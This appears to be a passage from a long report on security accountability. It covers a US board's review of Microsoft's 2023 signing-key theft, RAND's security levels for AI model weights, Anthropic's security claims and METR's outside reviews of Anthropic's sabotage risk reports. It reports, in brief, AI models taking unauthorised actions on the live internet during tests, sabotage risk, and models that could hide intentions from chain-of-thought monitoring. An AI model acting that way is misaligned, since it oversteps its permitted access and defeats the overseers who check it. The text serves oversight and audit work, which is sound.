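The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed up to 20 standing members. The director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appointed them from federal agencies and private companies. Members from private companies served unpaid, in a personal capacity, and could not use what they learned to benefit their employers.

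Members disclosed their finances, and the department's career ethics lawyers decided who had to step aside from a review. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, said in a podcast interview that his deputy had withdrawn because she worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft (Pell, Silvers and Patja, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*, 2024). A handful of others also withdrew, which left eight federal officials and four people from outside government. Dmitri Alperovitch took over as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that was one of the 20 organisations that briefed the board.

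The report lists the members who took part, but not those who withdrew or why. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended a robust public process for handling conflicts of interest, and some full-time members alongside those who kept their other jobs. The government's members also had an interest in the findings, because the board was reviewing the response to the attack. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency had all helped with that response, and each had an official on the board.

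The board had no power to demand evidence or enforce its recommendations, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Some companies had refused to help with an earlier review. Microsoft cooperated, giving the board extensive briefings and written answers from November 2023. Silvers said he thought the company had answered every question as well as it could.

### A key from 2016

When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that their software presents with later requests. The service signs each token with a secret cryptographic key, and its mail servers check the signature. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

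The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, tokens signed with that key also opened business and government mailboxes, so the hackers could access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

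The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a detailed access log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Victims without that licence could not see what the hackers had already done, even after Microsoft switched on the extra logging for them.

Microsoft disabled the key in late June but could not work out how the hackers had obtained it. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Nine months later Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen, and it lacked the logs to find out. It also hadn't determined whether the hackers had reached other keys.

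### The explanation Microsoft left online

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post with a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. According to the post, a signing system had crashed in 2021 and the key had ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of the system when it failed. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account. The Stack quoted an admirer who said the post had "reset the bar" for transparency.

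Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but left it online unchanged. The board kept asking whether Microsoft would correct it. Although the company was otherwise fully cooperative, it declined at one point to describe its deliberations, saying that this would disclose privileged legal advice.

Microsoft also told the board the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk. Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it and eight days before the date on the board's report.

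### From errors to culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board gave seven grounds for its judgment about culture, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| The board's ground | Value as evidence about culture |
|---|---|
| Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors | Strong where managers chose to accept a risk, weaker where engineers made a mistake |
| A customer, not Microsoft, detected the theft | Moderate, since detection was difficult |
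| Other providers had controls that Microsoft lacked | Strong, if those providers described their controls accurately |
| Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a company it had bought onto its network | Weak, as a single lapse with no proven link to the theft |
| Microsoft was slow to correct its public explanation | Strong, because this was a deliberate choice |
| Different hackers, linked to Russia, broke into Microsoft's own email and source code | Suggestive of a wider problem, but the board did not investigate this attack |
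| Microsoft's products are vital to security and the economy | None, although it is a reason to demand higher standards |

The board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its judgment on all of them together. But the failings overlap, since Microsoft's lack of controls that other providers had also appears among the avoidable errors and helps explain why a customer had to raise the alarm.

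The history of the key is among the best evidence of Microsoft's security culture. Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still did it by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021 the manual process caused a major cloud outage, and the company stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm to warn staff when a key was too old. A pause of a few weeks would have been defensible after an outage, but this one left the 2016 key working in 2023. Like BP's overdue inspections, the lapse shows what managers were willing to postpone.

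The board asked the other large American cloud providers about their own practices, because Microsoft's old key might have reflected an industry-wide habit. Google said it had rebuilt its identity system after an attack in 2009 that investigators linked to the same hackers. Where possible, it now records every credential it issues so that it can reject any others. Amazon signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. The board cited its meetings with these companies as the source, so the comparison relies on what Microsoft's competitors said about themselves.

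The board reported no survey of Microsoft's employees and no confidential interviews like those the Baker panel held with BP's workers. Readers cannot tell whether engineers had warned about the old key or whether a manager had overruled them. The board also worked backwards from a disaster, and investigators who do that will find bad decisions at almost any large company.

There is good evidence that Microsoft gave security too low a priority in the system that controls access to its customers' accounts, and that it was slow to admit what it didn't know. The board went further and called for reforms across the company's "full suite of products". The Russian break-in suggests that the board was right to do so, but it had not examined that case. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* took a more favourable view of the board's report, calling it a "well-earned rebuke" from a board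 that had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### Whether Microsoft saw a draft

Neither the charter nor the report mentions a stage at which Microsoft could read and correct a draft, though the company may have seen parts of one. Under the charter, the board needed written consent from whoever controlled non-public information to publish it, so Microsoft could stop the board from publishing facts that Microsoft had disclosed in confidence. That is a stronger power than correcting errors, but it did not extend to the board's conclusions. A majority of members had to approve the report, and the secretary of homeland security had to send it to the president unaltered.

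Microsoft had a chance during the inquiry to answer the criticism of its blog post. The board printed the company's "not material" defence and the board's reasons for rejecting it. Readers can therefore weigh that exchange, but not the corrections BP requested from the Baker panel.

### Microsoft reports on its own repairs

The board made 25 recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan and timeline for security reforms and to hold managers accountable for carrying them out. It also asked the company to consider putting security improvements ahead of new features. The board recommended that all cloud providers replace keys automatically, keep better logs and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

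Microsoft had started a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft expanded the programme to include the board's recommendations and promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on security milestones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report in *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (2024), his written testimony for a House committee hearing in June 2024. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that he also deflected some criticism of the company's practices at the hearing.

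Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024) matched the company's planned work to the board's 25 recommendations. It marked eight as not applicable to cloud providers. The label was fair, because the board had addressed those eight to government agencies and standards bodies. But one of them was the main provision for an outside check on the repairs. In it, the board asked CISA to verify each year which security practices the government's major cloud providers were using, and to publish the results.

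In the interview with Pell and colleagues, Silvers said CISA would carry out these annual assessments. Companies could refuse to take part, but CISA would publish the refusal, and he expected customers to notice. It is unclear whether CISA ever published an assessment.

Microsoft did publish progress reports. In its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. Outside experts were cautiously optimistic, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, but they were reacting to Microsoft's own account. Another report followed in April 2025. By November 2025 Microsoft was claiming "steady progress in every area and engineering pillar", quoted in Chambers's *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*.

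A count of engineers measures effort, not how many weaknesses they have removed. Reports of completed repairs also need checking, since BP's refineries had marked items closed before doing the work. Microsoft had a good reason to repair its systems properly, because it could lose government customers after another theft, but it also had a good reason to describe unfinished work favourably to them.

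The wording of some recommendations made compliance even harder to check. Commentator Paul Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected that Microsoft had not halted development of its core software, as it had during a security drive 22 years earlier. But the board had only asked Microsoft to "consider" giving new features a lower priority. Microsoft could comply by holding a meeting and deciding against it, and no inspector could show from its products that it had failed to consider the idea.

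### The board loses its members

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* reported that he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also removed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

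The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against at least nine telecommunications companies, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* noted that they could reapply. But the administration had appointed nobody by 16 September 2025, when *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) called for the board's revival. Jeff Greene had helped create the board and had served on it during the unfinished review. He was somewhat hopeful because the administration had kept the executive order behind the board while repealing others on cybersecurity.

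The board's charter was due to expire on 21 September 2025, five days after Greene's article, unless the secretary renewed it. The online encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board* has since described the board in the past tense, which is weak evidence that it has not resumed work. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the administration has revived the board or given its work to another body.

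The Cyber Safety Review Board had known that it was vulnerable. In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), it asked Congress to establish the board in law, which would also have given it a more reliable budget. Silvers repeated the request in 2024 and reported interest from both parties. He expected the argument to be about whether the board should have the power to compel evidence, and proposed letting only the federal members vote on using that power.

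### Repairs without a reviewer

Even before its members were dismissed, the board had no system for verifying that its recommendations were carried out. It investigated incidents and published reports, but left CISA to check the cloud providers' practices. Greene suggested that a revived board's staff should track recommendations between reviews, as their counterparts in transport safety do.

Anyone can still compare Microsoft's progress reports with the 25 published recommendations, but outsiders don't know the confidential evidence the board saw and have no recognised right to keep asking questions. Microsoft knew by November 2023 that the explanation in its blog post was wrong, but corrected it only after the board had asked repeatedly. If the company now learns how the hackers obtained the key, or concludes that it never will, it no longer has to explain itself to the people who investigated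 the theft.

CISA could take on more of this work, but that would be awkward because it also helps companies while they are under attack. According to Greene, companies feared during the response to Salt Typhoon that CISA would pass what they told it to the board, and he spent months assuring them that it would not. They were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the National Security Agency, even though both also had seats on the board. Companies may be just as guarded with an agency that helps them in an emergency and later publishes a judgment on their security.

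Congress can abolish a body it created or cut its budget, but an official cannot do either with a memo. The US Chemical Safety Board, which was established by law, kept one recommendation to BP open for nine years, through a change of administration. The federal government could also write repairs into its contracts. It buys cloud services from Microsoft, and the board that reviewed the company suggested using such contracts to make providers report attacks by foreign states. A contract could require Microsoft to prove that it had replaced its keys on schedule, and the department that signed it could enforce that requirement whether or not the review board still existed.

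## Standards for testing an AI developer's security

The Cyber Safety Review Board could base its recommendations to Microsoft on a theft that had already happened, but an auditor who arrives before any theft has to decide what good security would look like. *Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential report from the American research organisation RAND (2024), attempts to define this for AI developers by setting out five security levels.

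RAND's report covers only theft of the model's weights. A thief who has them gets the product of expensive training and can run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions. The weights are also easier to guard than the model's design, because they fill terabytes of storage and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize the design.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

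The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including 14 senior or security staff from frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. If a class scored above 1 on a method, the researchers added defences against that method to the level meant to stop that class. They adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, so the levels are based on informed judgment rather than experiments.

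| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, attack tests by an elite outside team |
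| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Some measures are existing standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government controls for sensitive information, and SL4 includes the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

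The definitions of the first four levels say that a system "can likely thwart" the attackers in question. A defence that will probably stop one attempt may still fail against a persistent enemy. The groups that SL4 is meant to stop can each mount more than 100 operations a year. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and a developer faces 20 of them:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

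The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They were also divided over how many people should have access to the weights. One group insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, and another considered such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. An auditor can therefore establish whether a company has the measures listed under SL4, but has much weaker grounds for saying that they would stop a state.

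RAND called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". To use them as audit criteria, someone has to decide what counts as implementing each measure and what evidence would prove it. A percentage would be a poor pass mark, because a developer with 95% of the SL3 measures could still have left a spare copy of the weights on an unprotected server, and strong defences elsewhere would not protect that copy.

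The levels also don't cover tampering with a model or attacks by the company's own agents on other people's systems, both of which an auditor should examine. They grade only the defence, whereas an assurance level grades the audit.

### The top level

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Its researchers believed that off-the-shelf products and normal industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers could keep stored weights on an isolated network, but customers need to reach the models online. Reaching SL5 would therefore require developing specialised hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing its weights. Some of this work could take years, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

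RAND's researchers have since become more optimistic about part of the problem. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings designed only to run finished models, which it says developers could build today with proven technologies. These buildings would have fixed software, limited network connections and limited physical access. The report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change a model every day could hardly work under those restrictions, so the proposal does not make SL5 practical for a whole company.

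Others are trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national programme for the United States to reach that level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also contains security duties.

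The framework now covers training methods as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and proposed a separate five-level scale for protecting them. These secrets are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief may need only a brief conversation or a look at someone's screen. A limit on outgoing data would do little to stop such theft, so a company could protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

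### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Software companies often answer business customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers describe the system to be examined and decide which services it includes. The examination must cover security, and the managers can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Companies usually show the report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

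ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that adopts it defines which parts of its business its security management system covers, assesses the risks and decides which to accept. It also explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An outside certifier checks the system, normally returns every year, and issues a new certificate after three years.

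These examinations are valuable because independent examiners can discover that a former employee still has a working account or that nobody reviews the logs. Many thefts begin with failures like these, and much of SL1 and SL2 is about preventing them. But a company can honestly earn a clean report even though a state could still steal its weights. Its managers might have limited the scope to the service that customers use and left out the research computers that hold the newest model.

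Even if the scope includes those computers, neither standard specifies which attackers the defences must stop. Under ISO 27001, a company could conclude that it cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, record the risk and have a senior manager accept it. The certifier would check that the company had followed its process. Similarly, if the rule for insiders is that a manager must approve everyone who can reach the weights, the control can pass even if managers have approved 400 people.

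The company's own AI agents are even harder to cover in such an examination. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may be using a correctly set up account with permissions that a manager approved, so an examiner who compared the account with the company's rules would find nothing wrong. The favourable review of Y-12's alarms in 2012 was similarly narrow.

### What Anthropic claims

AI developers also make their own claims about how well they protect their model weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a safety policy, a roadmap of goals and several risk reports. OpenAI, Google and Meta have made separate commitments, which readers can't judge from Anthropic's record.

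ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for its protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These included a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights, and preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems that store them.

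Such a limit works because the weights are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the system lets out only 1 megabyte a second (both figures invented), a thief needs more than three weeks:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's systems give the security team time to notice a theft. Some experts RAND consulted considered these limits extremely useful, but others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. An auditor would have to check that the limits applied to every way out, because a thief could use several at once.

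In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 was supposed to stop. Its policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard without reaching SL3. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it would be a major one for an auditor, because a successful theft by a skilled employee would no longer show that the company had failed its own standard.

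Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, security must now protect against insiders, and the industry-wide recommendations name SL4. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It also calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", although it promises to grade its progress on them openly.

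In the October 2026 version of that roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes its measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure how effective they will be against future attackers. The phrase "most attackers" is difficult to audit. Amateurs greatly outnumber state hackers, so a company could stop most attackers and still be unable to stop the few with the most to gain.

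The roadmap's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its examples do not include the main security goal. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full text with its full-time employees, board and trustees.

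### Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its goals online, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it says it achieved. In April 2026 it planned to study how its work would function under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components with cost and time estimates, was due on 15 May. On 5 May the company postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

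By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and tested how much they would slow its researchers. It now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security. An independent auditor might have accepted the inventory as complete and recorded the physical security work as unfinished. The postponement looks reasonable, because repairing known weaknesses can matter more than studying an ideal system.

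In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all its internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault. An outside assessor could use this method to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use, as Huawei's inspectors tried to do for network equipment. The assessor would first need to test the checking system, since otherwise it would be relying on the company's word that the models match.

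Decisions about releases also depend on the company's own judgment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying a model so that researchers could develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A six-week delay costs a company sales, so it is some evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but outsiders can't tell what level of security would satisfy the company.

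### What outsiders have checked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published reviews of two Anthropic reports. One of them, reviewed in March 2026, covers the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage and includes a section on the security of model weights (METR, 2026). It is unclear whether METR checked that section. METR (2026) listed its public evidence as the report itself, Anthropic's technical description of the model, outside research and METR's own measurements. Those sources could have added little to Anthropic's account of weight security. METR also received non-public evidence, including a fuller version of the report.

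The second review, which METR (2026) published in May, covered only the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, not the section describing the company's security controls.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on weight security. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, had been able to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

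| Anthropic's claim | Published result of an outside check |
|---|---|
| More than 100 controls protect the weights | None found |
| Two people must authorise access to the weights | None found |
| Limits on outgoing data slow down theft | None found |
| Nobody took weights in the 2026 contractor incident | None found |

The claims may be true, and someone may have tested them privately, even though no checks have been published. As early as 2024, Anthropic planned to hire outside experts to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. Such tests may have been rigorous, but without published results readers cannot tell whether the testers were allowed to try to reach the weights.

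A developer's claim that nobody took its model weights can be true even if unauthorised people used its models, so the wording of such claims matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters on dangerous biology questions that an ordinary customer would face. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It said that nobody took any weights.

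Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that on 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a testing environment run by another company, which shows that an audit of a developer's security has to include the outside companies that run its tests. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for all these tests, so they do not show how often the models would do the same in normal use.

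### Testing a limit on access to the weights

Suppose a developer claims that only 25 people can access the weights of its newest model, and that each needs a colleague's approval every time. An auditor would first ask for a list of every copy, including backups and copies on a cloud provider's machines, and search the network for any that are not listed. Restricting access to one copy does little to protect the weights if a researcher has left another in an ordinary folder.

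The auditor would then take the list of permissions directly from the systems that enforce them, because the company's own list may be out of date. The auditor would also have to identify people who aren't on the list but can add themselves to it or change a program that has access.

| Route to the weights (invented figures) | People |
|---|---|
| Named on the approved list | 25 |
| Administrators who can add themselves to the list | 9 |
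| Engineers who can change programs that read the weights | 14 |
| Cloud provider's staff with access to the machines | 6 |
| Total, if nobody appears twice | 54 |

In this example, the company's figure is accurate for the approved list but less than half the true total. The auditor would also count automated accounts and AI agents, since an agent that can read the weights may follow instructions from someone who can't read them. If the 14 engineers need a second person's approval for every change, the auditor might accept that they have no practical access on their own.

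Access logs show whether people follow the approval rule. The auditor would match each recorded access to an approval from a different person, dated before the access took place. Sampling gives a weaker result than checking everything. If 5% of accesses lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would still miss all of them about one time in 20:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A thief needs only one unapproved access, so it is better to check every entry in the log by computer. The log is reliable only if the people it records cannot edit it. The auditor can test for gaps by opening the file at an agreed time and checking that the log shows the access.

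Interviews can reveal exceptions that aren't in the company's written rules. An auditor might ask an engineer what happens if the model fails at night while the usual approver is asleep. The answer may be that the team shares an emergency password, or that colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, which would look like proper approval in the logs. Staff are more likely to admit either practice in a confidential interview.

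Finally, testers can try to break the rule. The company places a dummy file of about the same size as the real weights behind the same protections, so the testers can try to copy it without putting the model at risk. One tester starts with an ordinary employee's account. Another is authorized to access the weights but doesn't have a colleague's approval. Only a few trusted people at the company should know the date of the test, as with mock attacks at nuclear weapons sites. The auditor records whether the file got out, whether an alarm went off and how long the security team took to respond.

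A single successful theft by the testers would disprove the developer's claim that its model weights are secure, but a failed attempt proves less, because the testers might have lacked the skill, time or permission to try what a foreign intelligence service would. The audit report should state how long the testers had and which methods the company ruled out. It could also disclose the number of people with access to the weights, the share of accesses that had proper approval and the result of the test, since none of these would reveal where the weights are stored.

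## METR's access to Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that examined two of Anthropic's reports in the spring of 2026, once worked with far less access. In an early statement, it wrote that it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described its tests of both as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of this work. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the release of a model.

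METR's staff, who then belonged to the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task). They also never had the version that OpenAI released, so they could have missed a dangerous ability that only that version had. METR's admission of these limits was useful because a company gains credibility from saying that outsiders tested its model, even if those outsiders could not have reported a bad result.

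### Reviewing Anthropic's own case

In 2025 METR began reviewing reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. Anthropic chose the questions and presented the evidence, and METR looked for weaknesses in the argument. This gave METR access to material that the public could not see, but not the independent picture of the company that an auditor would have built up.

The first of these reports was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative, such as writing hidden flaws into software. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a previous decision about the model's autonomy.

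METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Such penalties could teach a model to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic at first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had seen only the published report would probably not have known to ask about this.

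METR wanted to compare the answers with the accounts of employees who had not read them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one volunteer and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer models.

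METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic was too confident it would have noticed any harmful tendencies in Opus 4, since the model might be able to act on them without spelling them out in its chain of thought. An earlier draft of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms. After Anthropic responded to some of them, the final version had 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

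Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions Anthropic was making to its own report. METR considered their scope, the company's reasons for them, how to weigh the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that nothing was missing elsewhere.

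In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that the public could not and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. Anthropic changed its report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained how they differed. METR also promised another update if changes in the final public version affected its opinions.

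### A conclusion METR accepted on other grounds

The May review was the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion about risk but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied instead on METR's own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had used it to automate a dangerous field of science.

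Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring.

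Five of the employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it called the published statement inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it also wrote an updated review without the criticism. But it recommended that readers use the original, which kept the mistake on record whether or not Anthropic corrected it. If an audited company could have a finding removed by fixing the fault, it would look better than it was.

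Anthropic had the right to veto the whole May review, but it did not use the veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

METR also assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and helps readers decide how far to trust a redacted report.

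### The promise and the negotiation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, which cited two people familiar with the talks. One of them said Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

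The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could discourage staff from speaking openly, as the BP lawyer may have done when the Baker panel questioned executives. A ban on working for two companies at once would interfere less with interviews, but it would make it harder to find experts, who are already scarce.

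Anthropic replied that Reuters's description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

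These replies partly confirm the Reuters account. Anthropic openly kept the right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI left open who decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technical secrets are often also evidence about risk, so a company could leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged but remove the facts that would persuade anyone else.

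More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR published its proposed terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. According to NDTV, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### The terms of 15 October

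Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, the risks that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

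The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, which is the design of the network that training fills with learned numbers. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

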